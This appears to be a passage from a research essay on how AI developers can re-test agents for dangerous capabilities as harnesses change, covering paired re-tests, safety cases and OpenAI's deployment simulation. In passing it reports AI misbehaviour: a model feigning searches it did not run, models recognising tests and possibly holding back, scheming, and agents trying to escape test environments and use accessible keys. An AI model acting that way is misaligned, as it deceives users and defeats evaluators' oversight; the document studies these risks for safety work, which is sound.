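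A more basic problem with comparing harnesses to new models is that developers normally assess a new model when they release it, so a large gain from the new model gets examined. A better harness may add much less capability and still carry an old model past a threshold after that model was assessed. This would be harmless only if attackers always moved to the newest model. If the new model has strong safeguards because it reached the threshold, and the old one has weak safeguards because it fell short, attackers may find the old model in a better harness more useful.

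### Twenty business days and a release a day

Anyone who accepts the strict view still has to explain how a developer could follow it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluation teams need enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and methods.

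AR counted 28 versions of Claude Code in August 2026. At that rate, about 25 new versions would appear during the 20 business days a team would need to assess one. A year would bring 336 versions, and a single team would need about 26 years (6,720 business days) to assess them one after another.

The company could run the assessments in parallel, but it would need about 25 teams working at all times. If it held each version back until its assessment was finished, users would get every bug fix and security fix four weeks late, and delaying security fixes carries its own risks.

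Limiting full assessments to major features would help a great deal. The earlier table of Claude Code updates lists 11 weeks with important additions between 23 March and 4 September 2026. Assessing each week's additions separately would take one team 220 business days, but the period had only 120. Two teams could do it, or one team could assess several additions together.

Some of the work can also go much faster than the 20-day figure suggests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes software that cut an evaluation's running time from weeks to hours by spreading it over hundreds of virtual machines. A team that repeats an old test also doesn't have to design it again. Automation saves much less time on biology exercises in which experts work with the model for days. By this arithmetic, a team can't run a new full assessment for every release, but it could run an automated check on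 each one.

### How makers of medical software handle changes

Makers of medical software have faced this problem for decades, since they can't repeat a whole approval process every time they correct a display. In the United States, a company whose device the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the company keeps a record for inspectors of why it didn't seek one. In guidance from 2017, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version it last cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all the changes since then.

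AI developers could adopt both practices. Comparing each new version with the last assessed one would account for the combined effect of the 15 small updates, and a regulator could examine the written reason for each decision not to reassess.

The FDA's approach to bug fixes applies less well to AI agents. The FDA usually does not require a new clearance for a change that only returns software to its cleared specification, because that specification describes the device it judged to be safe. But a claim that an agent cannot do something depends on how the agent performed in testing, bugs included. Repairing a faulty tool, such as the zoom tool in Anthropic's desktop-computer test, restores the tool's intended behaviour but can also raise the agent's score.

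A heart monitor that works better is usually also safer, but improving an agent can enable it to carry out an attack it was said to be incapable of. Device makers can often trace a hazard to a particular component, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a new set of instructions will affect a language model. The device precedent supports scaling the review to the change, but AI developers would therefore have to rely more on measurement and less on reasoning about the design.

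### Renewal when a change defeats a premise

The most defensible position between the strict and lenient views is that a developer must renew its claim when a change makes a premise of the original argument false. The European Commission's code contains a version of this rule. A signatory must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, that is a ground for updating its report.

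The invented developer's claim about hacking has at least five premises:

- The tests worked properly, so the agent's failures were due to the model's limits.
- The agent had every kind of access that matters for the attack.
- The harness was at least as good as the one the imagined attacker could use.
- A larger budget would not have raised the score much.
- Later gains will stay within the margin.

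The closer a model's result is to the threshold of 20 challenges, the smaller the improvement an update needs to defeat the last premise. Suppose one model solves 3 of the 50 challenges and another solves 10. The upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals are about 8 and 17, which are 12 challenges (24 percentage points) and 3 challenges (6 points) below the threshold. The table applies the test to four kinds of update, assuming that the evaluators gave the agent a browser but no subagents.

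| Update | Premise at risk | Model that solves 3 | Model that solves 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a crash in a permission dialog | None | Record the reason | Record the reason |
| New browser tool | Access | Record the reason | Rerun the challenges that use the web |
| Subagents on by default | Quality of the harness | Include in the next scheduled assessment | Renew the claim |
| Tenfold token budget | Budget | Test a sample with the larger budget | Renew, unless the score had levelled off |

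The crash in the permission dialog, which Anthropic fixed on 18 April, could not have affected a test without an approval step. Another bug that Anthropic fixed in April could have affected one, because tools from connected services could be missing on the agent's first turn when Claude Code ran without a user. If the evaluators had used that version, the agent might have failed some challenges because its tools hadn't loaded. They would have to check this even for the model that solved only 3 challenges, because its wide margin was calculated from the test's score and would be unreliable if the test was broken.

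In July, Anthropic added a browser to its desktop app. This is a modest change for an agent that already had a browser during testing. But if the evaluators had run every challenge without web access, the update would make the premise about access false. A low score would then help little, because the developer would have no evidence about attacks that depend on the web.

Whether subagents require the claim to be established again depends on the size of the measured gains and on whom the claim is about. A team of agents added 7.9 points on ProgramBench, which is more than the 6 points of room in the closer case but far less than the 24 in the other. Making subagents the default gives a skilled attacker nothing new, because that person could already have turned them on. For a claim about skilled attackers, the premise failed when the feature first became available, perhaps months before it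 became the default. An amateur may benefit only once the product starts subagents without being asked.

If an update gives the agent ten times the budget, the evaluators in the hypothetical example need to check how often it was still making progress when they stopped each original run after 100 actions. Extra tokens barely helped Opus 4.5 in METR's test of Claude Code, but Opus 4.6 kept improving with more tokens on hard web searches. Attackers who pay for their own tokens could always have bought more, so the update matters to them mainly if it lowers the price or lets the agent make better use of a long run.

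The premise-based test works only if the developer writes down the premises more precisely than METR stated its condition on affordances, and if someone notices when an update affects one of them. Few reviewers would have flagged in advance the five-line change that may have raised Qwen Code's score, so a developer also needs to measure capabilities regularly, whether or not anyone expects an update to matter.

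## How re-testing can keep up with product releases

Since full assessments can't keep up with daily releases, a developer needs a quicker way to compare each new version with the last one it assessed in full. Coding companies already do this to find out whether an update makes their products more useful, and developers can use much of the same method to test for dangerous capabilities.

### A procedure in four steps

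1. At the original test, record the model snapshot, the harness version, the tools and permissions, the budget and the result of every task.
2. When an update ships, list what it newly lets the agent see, do or spend.
3. Run a short automated suite with the same snapshot in both the old harness and the new one.
4. If the gain passes a limit set in advance, carry out a full assessment.

Testing the wrong snapshot can make a comparison misleading. Some testers found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, they had used an early internal checkpoint, and the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations was much stronger. Some developers are trying to assess one checkpoint in full and then use automated metrics to confirm that later ones have barely changed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that these techniques aren't reliable yet.

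Developers already commonly sort new models by what they add. According to the Forum, subject experts judge whether a new kind of ability changes the risks, and they may decide that longer context or basic computer use needs no extra testing if it adds little to what an adversary could already do. But experts can misjudge a feature, so it is safer to run the short suite on every version and use the sorting only to choose extra tasks, such as web challenges for a new browser or long projects for a memory feature. *CASPER* (2026) automates a similar choice for ordinary software testing. It uses logs of an agent's behaviour to estimate which groups of tests a change is most likely to have affected, and runs those groups first.

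Testers have to run the old harness again alongside the new one, because websites, servers and scoring programs may have changed since the original test. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) recommends the same design, keeping the model and its settings fixed while varying the harness, for studying whether agents report honestly on their work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the retrieval system changes.

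Cursor comes close to this routine. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how the company checks harness changes on a fixed set of tasks and then gives different versions to different users. Anthropic promised in April 2026 to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Both companies are checking whether the agent does good work, and neither mentions running hacking or biology tests on its updates.

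The Forum says that many developers may also decide in advance what rise in performance, or how much time, triggers a more comprehensive assessment. They may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the score comes close to a level of concern. So every part of the procedure is in use somewhere, but no developer appears to have published results from using the whole procedure to test for a dangerous capability after a product update.

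### Fourteen gains and four losses

Suppose the hypothetical developer now runs the same snapshot on 200 hacking challenges in both harnesses. With the new harness, the agent solves 14 challenges that it failed with the old one, and fails 4 that it used to solve. The other 182 results are the same, so the net gain is 10 challenges, or 5 percentage points.

If the update made no difference, each of the 18 changed results was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 14 heads in 18 tosses is

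(3060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁸ = 4048 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.015

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting exactly 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads. Luck alone would produce such a lopsided result about once in 65 comparisons.

Matching the results task by task makes the test much more sensitive, so the original record needs the result of every task. If the developer had kept only the totals, say 60 challenges solved before and 70 after, the corresponding probability would be about 0.14, and the developer would have had little reason to suspect a real change.

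The evidence of an improvement comes from the imbalance between gains and losses. The number of changed results is not evidence by itself, because 9% changed here, while Liu and Han saw 13% change on hard tasks when they only repeated a run.

The calculation indicates that the agent does better on these challenges with the new harness, but the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points. In the earlier example, a model that solved 3 of 50 challenges had 24 points of room below the threshold, and one that solved 10 had 6 points. If the new challenges are of the same kind, a gain of 9 points would leave the weaker model well below the threshold but could take the stronger one past it, so only the stronger model needs a full assessment.

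An update may have improved an agent even when the re-test shows no statistically significant change. If an update had no effect, the probability of seeing at least 12 gains in 18 changed results would be 0.12, so most researchers would put 12 gains and 6 losses down to chance. Yet the true improvement could be as large as 7 points, the upper end of the interval. The developer should therefore apply its limit to that upper end, and not wait for statistical proof that something has changed.

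Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At 336 versions a year, a developer that investigated every result this lopsided would have about five even if no version improved anything. It can rule out most of them by repeating the run, which costs far less than a full assessment.

The coin-toss reasoning holds only if the results change independently. If ten challenges all depend on a website that only the new browser can open, the developer has counted one improvement ten times. A server fault during the old harness's run could also create several false gains, so someone has to read the transcripts of the tasks whose results changed before drawing a conclusion.

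### Sixty failures in a row

An agent may also fail every attempt at the most dangerous tasks. Suppose it makes 60 independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the developer can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the agent might still succeed nearly 5% of the time, and at that rate an attacker who could make 20 attempts would probably succeed at least once. Lowering this upper bound to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

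Sixty failures can support a claim that the agent is unreliable at a task, but not that it will never succeed for someone who can keep trying unnoticed. Evidence of unreliability may be enough if each failed attempt would alert the defenders.

Attempts are rarely fully independent, since agents tend to fail the same tasks every time. If the 60 attempts were five at each of 12 tasks, and the agent always got the same result on a given task, the developer would have only 12 independent observations, and the bound would be 22%.

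The 60 failures are also evidence only about the harness that produced them, so after an update the developer has to start counting again to get the same bound for the new version. A paired comparison doesn't help, because an agent that fails every task in both harnesses produces no gains or losses to count. The Frontier Model Forum mentions partial credit as a remedy that some developers are exploring. If an agent used to stop at the second of an attack's eight stages and now reaches the sixth, the developer can see the improvement before the agent first completes the attack.

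### Getting by with fewer tasks

The best evidence on how long repeated testing takes comes from a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 runs of the agent's benchmark over 52 days, while the agent's models, prompts and tools kept changing. A full run has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The study used the earlier half of the runs to design shorter tests and the later half to check them.

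With 200 of the 519 questions, the most accurate method, which chose each question based on the agent's answers so far, estimated the full score with an average error of 1.03 points. The team adopted a simpler method instead. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. This gave an average error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for questions picked at random. The simpler method also uses the same questions in every run, so developers can match results question by question, as the paired calculation requires.

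The same 200 questions worked almost as well for five other families of agents that used different harnesses and tools. The average error was 1.47 points, which is encouraging for anyone testing a changing harness. But She and Lin didn't measure how often the shorter test would miss a real change. They recommend choosing the questions again after any material change to the agent, and periodically running the full benchmark to check the estimate.

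Some ways to save money on re-testing work poorly for showing that an agent can't do something. She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had consistently passed or failed. This was less accurate than the other methods, and for a dangerous capability it would skip the tasks the agent had consistently failed, where a new success matters most. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% by keeping those of medium difficulty. Across 33 harnesses, the smaller sets still ranked agents well but predicted their scores less accurately when the harness changed. A correct ranking isn't enough to show whether an agent has crossed a capability threshold, because that depends on its score.

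*AgentAssay* (2026) sets the number of attempts according to how much an agent's behaviour varies, and needs four to seven times fewer attempts for stable agents. An agent that fails every time also looks stable, so a developer would have to use this method carefully. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 20% of the usual evaluation budget to estimate the best scores that models can reach with a given amount of training compute. The savings come from choosing which of many open models to test on standard benchmarks, so they don't transfer directly to testing one model in a new harness.

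Developers also need to run a deeper study occasionally to learn what the scores on a short suite mean. The Frontier Model Forum says that automated comparisons take days, while tests of specific dangerous skills can take up to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold. Simulations of a whole attack, such as trials in which novices work with and without a model, need so many resources that developers may run them only periodically. Developers can use the results to learn which score on the shorter tests corresponds to real danger. After a large change to the product, they can't assume that this correspondence still holds. For example, novices with a hundred subagents may get much further than novices with a chat window, even if the agent's score on short tasks is the same.

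### Watching how people use the product

Companies can learn some things about an update only after people start using it. Cursor records what share of the agent's code remains in users' projects after fixed periods. It also uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction, since someone who moves on to the next feature is probably happier than someone who pastes in an error message. Heule and Katz report that Cursor sets alarms for unusual error rates, with a separate baseline for each tool and model.

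The same records could show that an update has expanded what the agent can do. If jobs that used to take users ten sessions suddenly take one, the developer has reason to test the new version sooner. Monitoring can refute a claim that the agent can't do something, but a lack of alarming cases doesn't confirm the claim, because few ordinary users attempt anything dangerous and attackers try to hide. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't see most of its use.

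Releasing an update gradually limits the damage it can do while this evidence comes in. After its problems with Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic said it would use a waiting period, a wider set of tests and a staged release for changes that might reduce the quality of the agent's work. A company could do the same for changes that might make an agent much more capable.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

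OpenAI has developed a way to estimate a new model's behaviour in ordinary use before releasing it, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those in the simulated replies.

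The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The rates of some kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of these changes in 12, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming the rates would not change.

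The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the same model produced 35.2 in the live product, about 21 times the predicted rate. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation's software and the live product it was meant to match. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

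For most kinds of misbehaviour, rates also varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this, but the researchers couldn't separate them from other causes.

Agents such as Codex are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. When the second model didn't have the extra information, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the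 time.

Deployment simulation tests a model's behaviour in normal use, so it does not directly test a claim that the model is unable to do something. A model that never helps with an attack in a million ordinary conversations may still be capable of helping with one. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for rare but severe risks. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

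The method is also weak on updates that add features, which matter most here, because old conversations contain few requests that call for a feature the product didn't have yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can access. A developer could still replay the same sessions with one model in the old and new harnesses to see whether an update changes the agent's behaviour on familiar work, but would need capability tests for unfamiliar work.

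### Dynamic safety cases

A re-test is more useful if the developer has decided in advance which conclusions it could overturn. Engineers in other industries have developed "dynamic safety cases" for this purpose, in which evidence from operation continually updates the argument that a system is safe. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the term to Denney, Pai and Habli. It also describes UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that requires developers to use measured indicators to track possible violations of their safety claims. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) says the aim is to confirm that the risk in operation stays at the approved level, even as the way people run the system gradually drifts.

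AI developers have mostly written safety cases for the moment of release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises this practice, since engineers in other fields maintain a safety case from early development until they take the system out of service.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found the same weakness in a real example. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The argument also covered the model's immediate successors within four months, but the six reviewers objected that it gave no measurable condition for when it would stop holding. They also couldn't tell whether it covered the harness, memory and tools. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's evaluations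 tested only the language model, one of the eleven components of a realistic deployment. Memory, web access and retrieved documents could make an agent more aware of its situation than those tests suggested.

The reviewers recommend that developers define which events reopen a safety case, how evidence from use feeds into it, and the limits within which it holds. They list updated scaffolding among the things that can quickly change capabilities. The table applies their advice to the five premises behind the invented developer's hacking claim. The limits in the table are also invented.

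| Premise | Indicator to track | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| The tests worked properly | Faults later found in the tools or scoring used for the tests | Any fault that could have caused a failure |
| The agent had the relevant access | Difference between the tools in the product and those in the test | A new tool that the attack could use |
| The harness was good enough | Best score by any public harness with the same snapshot | A score above the developer's own |
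| A larger budget wouldn't have helped | Score on a sample of tasks with ten times the tokens | A rise of more than 3 points |
| Later gains stay within the margin | Total gain since the last full assessment | An upper estimate above half the remaining room |

These indicators track the premises rather than the harm itself, because a developer can't wait to count attacks on power grids the way a car company counts near-collisions, which happen often. The approach therefore depends on having found the right premises. If an update made an attack possible by a route nobody had considered, every indicator in the table would stay the same, so the developer still needs outside reviewers and occasional open-ended tests.

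### Suites that become too easy

A test suite loses its value when the agent solves nearly every task. If an agent already solves 195 of 200 tasks with its old harness, a much better harness can add at most five. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says that the company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with help from extra training and human experts. Slater wants tests that use longer attacks and measure how much effort or money those attacks take. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, which most current tests lack.

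The cost of solving a task is a useful measure for product updates because it keeps changing after scores reach their maximum. If an update cuts the cost of solving a challenge from $500 to $5, the agent has become more dangerous even though its score is the same. When the developer replaces its tasks, it should also run the old harness on the new ones so that it can still compare the old and new harnesses. More realistic tests also need stronger containment. Slater reports that agents have tried to break out of their test environments and use keys they had access to.

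### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own sessions as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of sessions from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The evaluations included Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, two of the three that OpenAI later used to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.4 and self-improvement.

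A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily fail it on purpose. In these two evaluations, GPT-5.2's written reasoning never showed a belief that someone was testing its alignment. But the reasoning did discuss how the model was being overseen or graded in 17% of the Monorepo-Bench sessions, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

If a model holds back equally in both harnesses, a paired comparison may still detect an improvement, though both scores will be too low. The problem is worse if the new harness makes the test easier or harder to recognise, because the difference in scores then reflects the model's willingness to perform as well as its ability. The best available remedy is to build tasks from real projects, run them in the actual product with realistic simulated tools, and measure how often the model recognises the test in each harness. Fine-tuning a copy of the model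 on similar tasks is a further check on whether it was holding back.

### Features tested one at a time

The word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Updates can also combine to make an agent more capable. A scheduler and memory may each add little alone, but together they could let an agent continue a project for weeks.

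Ten features that users can turn on or off give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. A developer can instead test the product with every relevant feature turned on, then remove features one at a time to see which ones affect the results. Anthropic traced the harm from its word limits in a similar way, by removing lines from the system prompt.

An agent's average score can also stay about the same while its results on particular tasks change a lot. Hardy and colleagues found that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall. The developer should check which tasks the agent newly solves, especially if they complete a sequence of steps that an attacker would need.

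### Snapshots that are no longer available

A developer may still need a withdrawn model as a reference if it cleared later models by comparing them with that one. It can keep the model's weights and a working copy of the old harness, including the software the harness depends on. Before withdrawing a model, the developer can also run the old and new models on the same tasks to link their results.

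Outside evaluators lose access to a model on the day the company withdraws it. They can prepare by saving the result and transcript of every task, but these can't show how the old model would have done with a new tool. Evaluators would need continued access from the company to test that.

### Products that outsiders can't hold still

A version number doesn't always identify exactly what is being tested in a hosted product. When Anthropic investigated a bug that made Claude Code lose reasoning, an internal experiment on its servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. An outside evaluator testing the right version could have missed the bug too.

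Evaluators can reduce the effect of server changes on a comparison by alternating runs of the old and new versions over the same hours, so that any change affects both. They can also run the old version repeatedly to see how much its results vary without an intended update. Neither method works if the company no longer lets the old version connect to its servers, so a better remedy is for the company to give evaluators a frozen copy of the product, with a fixed model snapshot and a record of every server setting.

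Companies have little obligation to provide one, and evaluators have little power to insist. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks. One person interviewed attributes these problems to the need to stay on good terms with the companies.

Outsiders testing a model's behaviour can partly substitute public conversations for a developer's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The simulation's estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases. WildChat contains little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to Codex and Claude Code, so outsiders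 still need access to those products to find out what an update has added.
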